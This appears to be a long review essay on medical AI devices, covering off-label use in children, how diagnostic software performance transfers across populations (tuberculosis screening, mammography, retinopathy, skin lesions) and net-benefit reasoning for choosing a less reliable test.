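For most of the twentieth century, drug companies tested their products mainly on adults, and doctors worked out children's doses from adult ones, sometimes causing serious harm. In the 1950s, newborns died after receiving the antibiotic chloramphenicol because their livers could not yet break it down properly, and doctors had no trial results from newborns that could have shown the danger.

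Doctors have treated children with drugs even when the trials of those drugs left children out. *Survey of unlicensed and off label drug use in paediatric wards in European countries* (Conroy, Choonara and colleagues, 2000) followed 624 children in five hospitals. Of their 2,262 prescriptions, 39% were off-label and another 7% were for unlicensed medicines. Two thirds of the children received at least one prescription of either kind.

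US law began to reward paediatric research in 1997. A company that carried out the studies the FDA requested could get six more months of protection from generic competitors. In 2003 Congress began requiring companies seeking approval for many new drugs to study them in children, unless the FDA granted a waiver or a delay. An EU regulation that took effect in 2007 both required and rewarded paediatric studies.

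These laws produced a lot of new information. In the 1970s, only about a fifth of US drug labels had adequate information on children, and by 2009 about half did. But off-label prescribing remained common. Hoon, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings*, estimated that US doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at 18.5% of children's outpatient visits between 2006 and 2015, and that the rate rose during those years. About three quarters of these visits involved a drug the FDA had not approved for the child's condition. The reward also did little for older drugs that already had generic competitors, since their makers had no protection left to extend.

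Only part of this approach would carry over to medical AI. Regulators could require paediatric studies, but they couldn't reward them with longer exclusivity, because 510(k) clearance comes with none. The reward would have to take another form, such as public money for shared test data.

### How many AI devices are labelled for children?

The number of AI devices labelled for children depends on how researchers treat labels that mention children without giving an age range. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined 952 devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Only 42 of them, or 4.4%, had labels that specifically covered ages between 0 and 17, and five of these were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages", which brings the total to 144. That is close to the count in *US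 FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, where Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) included any explicit mention of children and found 149 such devices out of 876. The FDA's list had grown to 1,430 authorisations by December 2025, according to Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*.

Most labels don't mention age. Zapotoczny and colleagues found no mention of it for 565 of the 948 devices with an available statement. They point out that US labelling regulations for drugs include instructions on children, while those for devices have no general instructions on age. When a label doesn't mention age, it's hard to say whether using the device on a child is off-label.

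Even a label that includes children may have no paediatric data behind it. Of the 149 devices in the count by Brewster and colleagues, 28 had public summaries reporting that the test data included children. Another 22 were reported as tested only on adults, and for the remaining 99 it was unclear whether the maker had tested children. A doctor who uses one of those 22 devices on a teenager is within the label but may have no evidence from children, whereas a doctor who uses IDx-DR on a teenager, which is outside its label, can consult a study of its accuracy in young people and a randomised trial.

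Zapotoczny and colleagues found no eye devices specifically labelled for children. They propose that the FDA record age limits in a standard format, and that makers of "all ages" devices report results for children or justify leaving them out. They also warn that stricter evidence requirements could discourage companies from developing paediatric devices.

### The ACCESS trial and other off-label cases

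The ACCESS trial by Wolf and colleagues shows what careful off-label use can achieve. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the investigators recruited patients at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore who had no known retinopathy and hadn't had an eye examination in the previous six months. Staff photographed the eyes of patients in the AI group during their clinic visit. The photography took about ten minutes and didn't require drops to widen the pupils. The control group received a referral to an eye specialist, a scripted explanation, and a handout on how to arrange the examination.

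In the AI group, 100% of patients completed the examination, against 22% in the other group. The study's design made this gap almost certain, because patients in the AI group had their eyes photographed at the visit where they enrolled, while the others had to make another trip. Avoiding that trip is also the system's practical advantage. Only six of the 170 eligible patients declined to take part.

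The trial's second outcome was whether patients saw an eye specialist. In the AI group, Wolf and colleagues counted only the 25 patients with a positive result, and 16 of them (64%) saw one within six months. In the control group they counted everyone, so the figure was again 22%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because patients who have just heard that they may have eye disease have a stronger reason to see a specialist.

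Comparing how much disease each approach found is more useful. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the program found all of the roughly ten cases in the AI group and raised about 15 false alarms. If the control group had a similar amount of disease, about ten of its members had retinopathy too. None of the 18 who saw a specialist had it, so ordinary referral probably missed all ten during those six months. The numbers are small and the specialist's review is a weak reference standard, but the results suggest the off-label test was much better than the care these patients would otherwise have received.

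ACCESS doesn't show that the program is safe for children when used alone, because a retina specialist checked every photograph to avoid missing disease and an independent board monitored safety. Some participants already knew the system from an earlier study, which may have made them more willing to use it. Abràmoff, one of the investigators, founded the company that makes the program. The trial was too small and too short to show whether screening prevented vision loss. The same centre enrolled patients in a follow-up study, ACCESS2, from July 2022 to April 2025, according to *Neuroretinal Layer Thinning on OCT Imaging and Hemoglobin A1c in Youth*, a paper on some of its participants. Data from such studies could eventually support a wider label.

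A hospital can also test a device on children without using the results in their care. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), Agarwal, Rau and colleagues ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 old chest X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. The program's European certificate covers people aged 14 and over. It caught 87.5% of the X-rays with a relevant abnormality and cleared 82.3% of the rest, but it cleared only 74% of normal X-rays in children under seven. The researchers think it may have mistaken the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart or a mass.

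Other devices have done worse. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* that performance dropped in children in 18 of 20 studies. They also cite a 2022 warning from US radiologists that programs trained on adults to sort scans by urgency could move children with important findings down the queue and delay their treatment.

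### How AI differs from drugs

A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can often adjust the dose as the patient responds, but the damage from a missed case of retinopathy may not become obvious for years. Clinicians may also be unable to tell why an AI result is wrong. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* notes that children's growth plates can look like fracture lines on an X-ray. A radiologist who knows this can overrule a false alarm, but the frontline doctors who most need the program's help are less likely to recognise one. With IDx-DR, no doctor reads the image, so the clinician's judgement is mostly limited to whether to use the program.

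A program that misreads a certain kind of eye will also tend to misread it in every clinic that uses the program, but each clinic may see too few cases to notice. Suppose a clinic screens 200 children a year and ten of them (5%) have retinopathy. On average, a program with a sensitivity of 85.7% would miss one or two of the ten cases, and one with a sensitivity of 70% would miss three. The clinic couldn't reliably tell these programs apart after a year, even if a specialist rechecked every eye. Fifty such clinics could easily tell them apart by pooling their results, because the programs would miss about 72 and 150 of the 500 cases.

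But a program's consistent error is easier to correct than the varied mistakes of many doctors. Agarwal and colleagues found that raising Lunit's alarm threshold from 15 to 44.5 increased its specificity in children from 82.3% to 92.4% but reduced its sensitivity from 87.5% to 80%. In their sample, this would have meant about 76 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed abnormalities. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how the hospital uses the program, but a software update could apply a better setting everywhere at once.

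A manufacturer can also design software not to run on patients outside the label, which isn't possible with a drug. An age lock on IDx-DR would have prevented careless use in children, but it would also have prevented the ACCESS trial unless the company had made an exception for research. The case for a lock is much stronger when a use is contraindicated than when nobody has studied it.

### Two proposals for regulating off-label AI

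Davis wants the FDA to issue a binding rule that makes manufacturers of AI devices assess foreseeable off-label uses before authorisation and publish the risks in the user manual. The FDA would continue to monitor devices after sale and review the rule perhaps every five years. It would also work with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, on standards for making algorithms more transparent. State medical boards, which license doctors, would require training in AI. Davis expects companies to object to the delay, but argues clear warnings would reduce their liability.

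The rule would work well for IDx-DR. Use in children was easy to foresee, and a manual that listed the program's higher false-alarm rate in young patients would help doctors decide whether to use it. The rule would achieve less for an unmeasured group, because a manufacturer can assess a risk without collecting any data and might just add a general warning to protect itself in court. The rule also depends on knowing which uses are off-label, and a company could avoid much of the work by leaving age off the label. The rule would therefore also have to require makers to state which ages they tested.

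Davis acknowledges that the training proposal has practical problems. Five states don't require continuing medical education, and many medical boards are short of money and staff. Training could teach doctors to ask who was in the test data, but that information often isn't public.

Whitney and colleagues compare three ethical models of responsibility for the off-label use of AI in medical imaging and prefer a forward-looking, collective one. Developers, healthcare organisations, clinicians and patients would agree in advance on what each should do to make a use safe, instead of assigning blame after an injury. Whitney and colleagues accept that off-label use can cause harm, but think a complete ban would deprive some patients of benefits.

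This model suits AI because blaming someone for an error works poorly when nobody notices it. The ACCESS trial had many of the model's features, since families gave consent, a specialist checked the photographs and a separate board monitored safety. But an ordinary clinic doesn't have the trial's funding and might not be able to afford a specialist to review every image. Sharing responsibility can also let each party assume that another is doing the work. Pooling results from many clinics is the clearest example, because everyone would benefit but no single clinic has much reason to organise it.

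The manufacturer is in the best position to track how a device performs in the groups its label excludes, since it supplies every clinic that uses the device. EU law already goes some way toward this. Team-NB (2022), an association of European notified bodies, notes that manufacturers should actively look for off-label use when they follow up a device after sale, although the law doesn't define the term. A US version could require companies to report how their devices perform in the excluded groups that doctors are already treating. Regulators could then use that evidence to widen the label or add a contraindication.

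## How well do medical AI systems perform in populations they were not built on?

Transferability is how well performance measured in one population or setting holds in another. Programs trained on adults often do worse on children's X-rays, and similar problems arise when a system moves to another country or a newer scanner. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a program for finding abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity ranged from 56.6% to 100% across five sets of images, even though its threshold for flagging an image stayed the same.

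A hospital can fix some of these failures itself. If the system still tends to give higher scores to patients with the disease than to patients without it, the hospital can restore an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms by changing the alarm threshold. If the system no longer does this, no threshold will work well, and the developer has to retrain it on data from the new population.

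The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the same as the c statistic for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Recalibration, which turns the scores into more accurate probabilities, normally doesn't change it either, because it keeps patients in the same order.

### Why performance changes

The simplest reason a medical AI can perform differently in a new population is that the disease is more or less common there. Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, tested 1,392 adults who had gone to clinics in five countries with a cough lasting at least two weeks. In India and the Philippines 9% of them had tuberculosis, compared with 38% in Vietnam. If a test had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in both India and Vietnam, about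 65% of its positive results would be correct in Vietnam but only 23% in India.

If a system reports probabilities and only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct them with arithmetic. The odds of disease are its probability divided by one minus that probability, and

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

Suppose a model built where 38% of patients have tuberculosis estimates a patient's risk at 50%. Adjusting that estimate for a population where 9% have the disease lowers it to about 14%, and the adjustment requires no new training data.

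Populations can also differ in their mix of patients, including how many have had tuberculosis before. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial programs on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa. At a threshold of 0.5, one program, qXR, correctly cleared 87.3% of people without tuberculosis who had never had the disease, but only 37.3% of those who had had it before. Old infections can leave scars that are hard for both software and human readers to distinguish from active disease.

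In the five-country study, 12% of participants in Uganda and 38% in South Africa had previously been diagnosed with tuberculosis. If qXR's specificities for people with and without that history held everywhere, its overall specificity would be about 81% with the Ugandan mix and 68% with the South African one. A separate threshold for people with a history of tuberculosis doesn't solve the problem of low specificity. The one Qin and colleagues found caught 90% of cases in that group but correctly cleared only a third of those who didn't currently have the disease. Doing better would take training data with many more X-rays of scarred lungs, and perhaps information that an X-ray doesn't contain.

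Equipment is another cause, and is sometimes easier to correct. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google program that reads mammograms. The program would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older scanner, but 10.9% when they came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. If a new scanner raises everyone's score by a similar amount, raising the recall threshold corrects the problem.

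A threshold won't help if the program has learned to treat the equipment as a sign of disease. The 2019 review describes a program that had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. Hospitals tend to use these machines on patients too ill to move, so the association worked in the original data. It would be useless in a field hospital that X-rays everyone with a portable machine, and the developer would have to retrain the program not to rely on it.

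A disease may look different in a new population. In children under five, severe tuberculosis often enlarges the lymph nodes in the chest until they narrow or push aside the large airways. *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children* notes that doctors don't often see this in adults. A program trained only on adult X-rays has had little chance to learn this sign, so it also needs training on children's X-rays.

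Finally, the labels may mean different things. Developers often take diagnoses from hospital codes, and hospitals may use different versions of the international coding system (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*). A change in definition can have a large effect. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, a Brazilian study of 179 patients aged up to 14, reports that the program CAD4TB caught 52% of cases confirmed in a laboratory. In the same patients, and at an almost identical threshold, it caught 34% of cases defined by the health ministry's clinical scoring system, which counts many unconfirmed cases.

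Researchers comparing a program's performance in two countries have to check that both use the same definition of the disease. If the definitions differ, relabelling the test data may be enough to make the comparison fair. But if the program was trained on labels that don't match what doctors need to know, it will have to be retrained on better ones.

### Tuberculosis screening in adults

About 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2022 went undetected. Chest X-rays can find many of these cases, but the countries with the most tuberculosis often have few radiologists. Screening programmes therefore use software to score the X-rays, and ask anyone whose score is above a threshold for a sputum sample. The diagnosis depends on the laboratory result, so a false alarm normally leads to an unnecessary test rather than unnecessary treatment.

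Thresholds for these programs transfer badly to new populations. Qin and colleagues tested thresholds that had given a sensitivity above 95% in an earlier evaluation of the same software versions. Most people in that evaluation were 55 or older, and fewer than 1% had HIV. The table shows how the same thresholds would have performed in South Africa.

| Program | Threshold from the earlier evaluation | Sensitivity there | Sensitivity in South Africa |
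|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.441 | Above 95% | 83% |
| InferRead | 0.538 | Above 95% | 76% |
| CAD4TB | 46 | Above 95% | 66% |

CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3 on its 0-to-100 scale to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases in the South African sample. In the five-country study by Crowder and colleagues, the same major version reached 90% with a threshold of 28.6. One likely reason is that everyone in the five-country study had a persistent cough, while 57% of the South Africans with tuberculosis had an abnormal X-ray but no symptoms. People with earlier or milder disease probably get lower scores.

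CAD4TB's ranking of patients changed much less, with an AUC of 0.90 in the five-country study and between 0.84 and 0.86 in South Africa. A South African screening programme that copied the threshold of 28.6 would have missed many cases, but one that set its own threshold could still have used the software. It would have had more false alarms, since specificity at 90% sensitivity was 55.7% in South Africa, compared with 70.3% in the five-country study.

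Qin and colleagues left people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray out of the South African figures, because the survey hadn't tested their sputum. They think this probably made the programs look more accurate than they would be in the whole population.

Performance also varied between countries in the study by Crowder and colleagues. The best scheme combined CAD4TB with a blood test and counted a positive result on either as a positive screen. With the same thresholds in every country, it caught all 23 cases in India but only 18 of 29 in the Philippines. The samples are small, but the confidence intervals (85% to 100% and 42% to 79%) don't overlap. Prevalence can't explain the difference, because it was 9% in both countries. Crowder and colleagues suggest that patients may have come to the clinics at different stages of the disease.

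The same scheme detected 94.2% of cases in men and 81.4% in women. Separate thresholds raised sensitivity to 90% in women, but specificity then fell below the World Health Organization (WHO) minimum target of 70%. In the Philippines, even with local thresholds, only one of the schemes met both the sensitivity and specificity targets. For these groups, changing the threshold to detect the missed cases would also mean sending more healthy people for tests.

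HIV was a particular worry because it can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. The 12 programs generally ranked people with HIV slightly less accurately, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 65 people in the sample had both tuberculosis and HIV, so a sensitivity of 90% in this group would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. In the five-country study, the combined scheme caught 89.5% of cases in people with HIV and 90.2% in people without it, though it appears to have raised more false alarms in people with HIV. Two earlier evaluations found CAD4TB significantly worse in people with HIV, so newer versions may have improved.

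Age made a clearer difference. Eleven of the 12 programs were better at ranking people aged 15 to 34 than people aged 55 or over. Older people are more likely to have scars from past tuberculosis or other lung disease, so medical history may explain part of the age difference.

### Setting a threshold locally

WHO advises screening programmes to choose thresholds using their own data. It recommends a study in which everyone gets a confirmatory test, or at least enough people to show how many cases each threshold would miss. Many programmes can't afford that. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

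Before a mobile clinic had the CAD4TB software, its radiologists referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for sputum tests. The team then ran the software on the same X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, so referring everyone who scored at least 27 would have sent the same number of people for testing. The team set the initial threshold slightly lower, at 25, to catch more cases.

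The local laboratory could handle about 30 referrals a day from the software, and the clinic screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most roughly 35% of them. After two weeks it was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the referral threshold to 28, and eight months later to 32. Over the year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of tuberculosis.

This method kept the laboratory's workload manageable, but it couldn't measure sensitivity, because people who scored below the threshold gave a sputum sample only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned. When the threshold rose from 28 to 32, the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The software may have started missing more cases, or the later neighbourhoods may have had less tuberculosis. Testing a random sample of low scorers would have helped to distinguish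 these explanations.

A much larger study in Uganda, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap in its data. It screened 52,835 people with qXR, and 83% of them scored below 0.1, the lowest threshold the study used for sputum testing. Most of the uncertainty about the software's accuracy comes from these people, because they were not tested. The main analysis assumes that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, which gives qXR a sensitivity of 79.1% at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. If the true proportion were 0.3%, sensitivity would be 65.6%.

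Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. A score of 0.47 in a man under 40 and 0.89 in a woman of 40 or over both meant about a 2% chance of a positive sputum test. The separate thresholds raised estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is modest, but it requires no retraining and uses only information that every clinic already collects.

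### WHO's age limit

WHO first recommended computer-aided TB detection software in 2021, for people aged 15 and over. In June 2025 it approved six products after an independent evaluation but didn't extend the recommendation to younger patients, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A guideline from WHO (2025) also kept the original wording. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, attribute the age limit to insufficient evidence on the software's accuracy and clinical effects in children.

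The available evidence supports caution. Palmer, Seddon and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, tested CAD4TB on South African children and then retrained it on children's X-rays. *From gaps to progress*, a review of tests for childhood tuberculosis, reports that retraining raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.78 for laboratory-confirmed cases, and from about 0.58, which is close to guessing, to 0.72 for X-rays that suggested tuberculosis.

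*From gaps to progress* also cites multinational studies in which a later version of CAD4TB detected 43% to 50% of confirmed cases in children. The Brazilian figure of 52% is similar, but it comes from 25 confirmed cases, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients, which tends to overstate a test's accuracy. A lower threshold would have detected more cases, but with an AUC of 0.71 it would soon have led to referrals for a large share of the healthy children.

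WHO's age limit doesn't match the biology exactly. The software tends to do better in older children, whose chests and disease look more like those of adults, so a 14-year-old may have more in common with the validated group than with a toddler. Studies that report results in narrow age bands could justify lowering the limit before there is enough evidence for the youngest children.

### Retinopathy, COVID-19 and pregnancy

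Programs that detect diabetic retinopathy have transferred between countries more successfully. Bellemo and colleagues (2019) took a program trained on patients in Singapore and tested it on retinal photographs of 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia. It identified 92% of the eyes that needed referral and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. Retinal colour varies between people, but diabetic lesions look much the same in both countries.

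Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested a Google program in everyday care in Thailand, where it read retinal photographs of 7,651 patients during their visits to nine primary-care sites. The program had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists reviewing the same photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. These figures cover only usable photographs, and clinics also have to deal with patients whose images such a system rejects.

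Models that use hospital records are harder to apply to new populations than programs that read images, because the records depend on how each hospital works. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models at specialist infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam that UK hospitals had used to identify COVID-19 from routine blood tests and vital signs. Specialist hospitals see a selected group of patients, so far more of them had COVID-19, and those who didn't often had other infections. The models performed worse than in the UK. Adapting them with Vietnamese data helped, and retraining on local patients worked better than only changing the threshold.

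In ultrasound, good results in Africa have come from collecting African data at the start. Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested an AI tool for estimating gestational age on 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina. Staff with no ultrasound training moved a small probe across the abdomen without looking at the images, which the software then analyzed. Its average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for expert sonographers using standard machines.

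The underlying model was trained on data from women in the same two places. The study therefore shows that the tool works with new users and cheaper equipment, but it is weaker evidence about how well the tool works for women elsewhere, such as in Ethiopia or India. It also shows that developers can include a group in the validated population from the start instead of adding it years later.

### Skin disease on dark skin

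Dermatology has a longer record of failure, because developers trained many early programs on public photo collections that showed mostly light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, chosen to cover light and dark skin. They then used the photographs to test three existing programs that classified lesions as benign or malignant.

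The three programs had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin types and 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest, where one program did no better than chance. All three had done much better in their original tests. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the programs could barely rank lesions on dark skin. When the researchers retrained two of the programs on the diverse photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed.

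Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. Developers often use such judgements to label their training images, so adding more photographs of dark skin could also teach a program the dermatologists' mistakes. Laboratory diagnoses avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and doctors mainly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious.

The three programs are old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current products. But a program with a good overall figure can still fail in patients with dark skin, as with the pulse oximeter.

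### Breast screening in the UK

Performance mostly held up in the largest of these studies, a breast screening evaluation by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues. The Google program read old mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services, and the investigators followed the women's records for 39 months. The program caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%.

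Those sensitivities look low because they count cancers that doctors found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. If only cancers detected at the original screening count, the program caught 91.3%. Here too, the definition of disease changes the result more than most differences between patients do, so anyone comparing the UK figure with another country's would have to check the follow-up period first.

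Kelly, Wilson and colleagues found no notable disadvantage for the program, compared with the first reader, by age, ethnicity, breast density or local deprivation. In two small groups, the program failed the planned test, which required showing that its sensitivity was no more than five percentage points below the reader's. In the most deprived tenth of areas, its sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was about five points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

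Even in a study of this size, the mixed-ethnicity group had only 21 cancers in 1,132 examinations, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The investigators estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per subgroup.

Several features of the study made success more likely. The developers had trained the program on mammograms from many countries, clinics and scanner manufacturers. They also set a separate threshold for each service, using earlier images from that service. They may already have used images from UK patients, since the investigators had a rule for replacing any women whose images had been used to train or test the program. The study also left out women with breast implants and most women who hadn't returned for a later screening, a group that may include more people with poor access to care. Many of the investigators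 work for Google.

The team then ran the program at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds mainly with images from 2016. In the first weeks, the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

The program's ability to rank mammograms had not changed. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the old images under a comparable definition of cancer. The thresholds were out of date, partly because the services had bought newer scanners. After the investigators raised them, the program's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second. They had aimed for a rate no more than two percentage points above the human reader's, and only the first service met that target.

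Recall rates were used because they were available within days, while it takes years to learn which cancers a program has missed. But a program can have the right recall rate and still recall the wrong women. Screening detected 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London study, too few to compare ethnic groups or to notice a moderate fall in sensitivity.

### What predicts transfer

A patient's nationality or ethnicity is a poor guide to whether a program will work. A retinopathy program from Singapore did well in Zambia, while the breast program's recall rate rose by more than half on images from a newer scanner by the same manufacturer. More useful questions are whether the disease looks the same in the new clinic's images and whether many of its patients have other conditions that resemble the disease. Skin colour matters a great deal in dermatology because the program has to distinguish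 the lesion from the surrounding skin. It matters much less for a mammogram or a chest X-ray, although ethnicity can still be associated with differences in past illness, access to care or the stage of disease at which people see a doctor.

The training data also matter, and their variety probably matters more than their size. A program trained on a million images from one hospital can still come to rely on features specific to that hospital's scanner. Images from many clinics and machines make such shortcuts less reliable during training, so the program is more likely to learn the signs of disease. Records of blood tests and treatments are harder to vary in this way, because each hospital decides whom to test and when.

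A good result in one new population is encouraging, but measuring how much performance varies takes several sites. Suppose researchers have measured a program's sensitivity precisely at k similar sites, and s is the standard deviation between them. If the results follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next site is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that gets smaller as the number of sites grows. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval is about 69% to 91% after 20 sites and 65% to 95% after five. After two sites it is too wide to be of any use, and after one there is no way to calculate it. The formula also assumes that the next site resembles the others, so results from 20 adult clinics give no interval for a children's hospital.

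The tuberculosis and breast studies suggest that a good ranking of patients is much more likely to carry over to a new population than a good threshold. A hospital with similar patients can reasonably use a strong AUC from elsewhere to decide which program to try, but it should set the threshold itself and expect to change it. Nguyen and colleagues add that the hospital should recheck the threshold after any substantial software update, since a new version can give the same X-ray a different score.

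## When is a less reliable system better for a patient than the care otherwise available?

A system that loses accuracy in a new population can still be worth using there if patients would otherwise get worse care. Most of the young people in the control group of the ACCESS trial were referred to a specialist they never saw, and a fairly weak test could have improved on that. To compare a weak test with the care patients would receive without it (the comparator), we need to put detected cases and false alarms on the same scale.

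### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the cases a test finds and subtracts something for each false alarm:

net benefit = true positives − w × false positives

Here w is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a detected case. If w is 0.05, the harm of 20 false positives equals the benefit of one detected case.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) have the disease. Its tool worked well elsewhere, but in this group its sensitivity falls to 60% and its specificity to 80%. The table compares the tool with three alternatives, with w = 0.05. The last column shows the sensitivity the tool would need, at the same specificity, to match each alternative.

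| Option | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit | Tool's break-even sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded tool | 60% | 80% | 30 | 190 | 20.5 | |
| Specialist | 85% | 90% | 42.5 | 95 | 37.75 | 94.5% |
| Nurse | 50% | 90% | 25 | 95 | 20.25 | 59.5% |
| No screening | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19% |

The tool is far worse than the specialist, about as good as the nurse and much better than no screening.

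The specialist's score applies only if all 1,000 people attend. If only 22% did, as in the ACCESS control group, and they were typical of the rest, specialist screening would score 8.3 and the tool would be better for the group as a whole. Attendance would have to exceed 54% for specialist screening to score higher. A patient who is sure to attend is still better off seeing the specialist.

The comparison with the nurse depends heavily on w. The tool finds five more cases but raises 95 more false alarms, so it scores lower than the nurse once w exceeds about 0.053. Prevalence also matters, because in a group where only 1% have the disease, the same tool would score −3.9, which is worse than no screening.

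Doctors rarely state a value for w, but they imply one whenever they decide how much risk justifies treatment. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out the standard formula, which goes back to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. A doctor should treat a patient whose probability of illness is above

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

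where the harm is what a healthy patient loses by being treated and the benefit is what an ill patient gains. Dividing the top and bottom by the benefit gives w / (1 + w), so a w of 0.05 means acting on any risk above 4.8%. A US guideline recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. That implies a w of about 0.017, or about 59 women treated unnecessarily for each one who would have developed cancer.

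Clinicians who disagree about treatment often disagree about how harmful unnecessary treatment is compared with leaving a disease untreated. Several national guidelines call for laboratory proof of tuberculosis before treatment starts, which makes sense if unnecessary treatment is very harmful. But sputum culture detects no more than 60% of cases, according to *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, an interview study of physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Clinicians at referral hospitals there argue that most patients with clinical signs of the disease should be treated even if they test negative.

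### False reassurance

A break-even sensitivity of 19% against no screening is suspiciously low, because a tool with that sensitivity would flag sick people slightly less often than healthy ones. It breaks even because the formula scores a missed case as no worse than never having been screened. But a patient who gets a false all-clear may ignore symptoms that would otherwise have led to a diagnosis.

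We can also subtract a penalty, r, for each missed case, again measured relative to the benefit of detecting one. The tool misses 20 of the 50 cases, so its score is 20.5 − 20r, and it is worse than no screening when r is above 1.025.

A missed case can do that much harm if many patients would have been diagnosed anyway. Suppose symptoms would reveal a proportion p of cases in time, but a false all-clear stops all of those patients from seeking help. On average, finding a case then adds only 1 − p of the full benefit, while missing one takes away p, so r equals p / (1 − p). With w still at 0.05, the tool is worse than no screening once p reaches just over half. If its sensitivity were only 30%, it would be worse once p reached about one in seven.

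The nurse also gives false reassurance, missing 25 cases while the tool misses 20. If patients trust both equally, counting the harm of false reassurance makes the tool compare better with the nurse but worse with no screening.

### Choosing when performance is unknown

For an unmeasured group, the clinic has no reliable estimate of the tool's sensitivity to put into the formula. Suppose evidence from similar tools suggests it is between 35% and 90%, and the specificity is still 80%. The tool's net benefit could then be anything from 8 to 35.5, compared with 20.25 for the nurse.

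If the clinic's manager can judge how likely each possibility is, the natural choice is the option with the higher expected net benefit. People often have no credible basis for such judgments, and *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* describes two rules for that situation. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances.

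| Rule | Tool | Nurse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit, 35% and 90% equally likely | 21.75 | 20.25 | Tool |
| Expected net benefit, 35% twice as likely as 90% | 17.2 | 20.25 | Nurse |
| Worst case (maximin) | 8 | 20.25 | Nurse |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 12.25 | 15.25 | Tool |

If the tool's sensitivity is really 35%, choosing it costs 12.25 compared with the nurse. If it is 90%, keeping the nurse costs 15.25.

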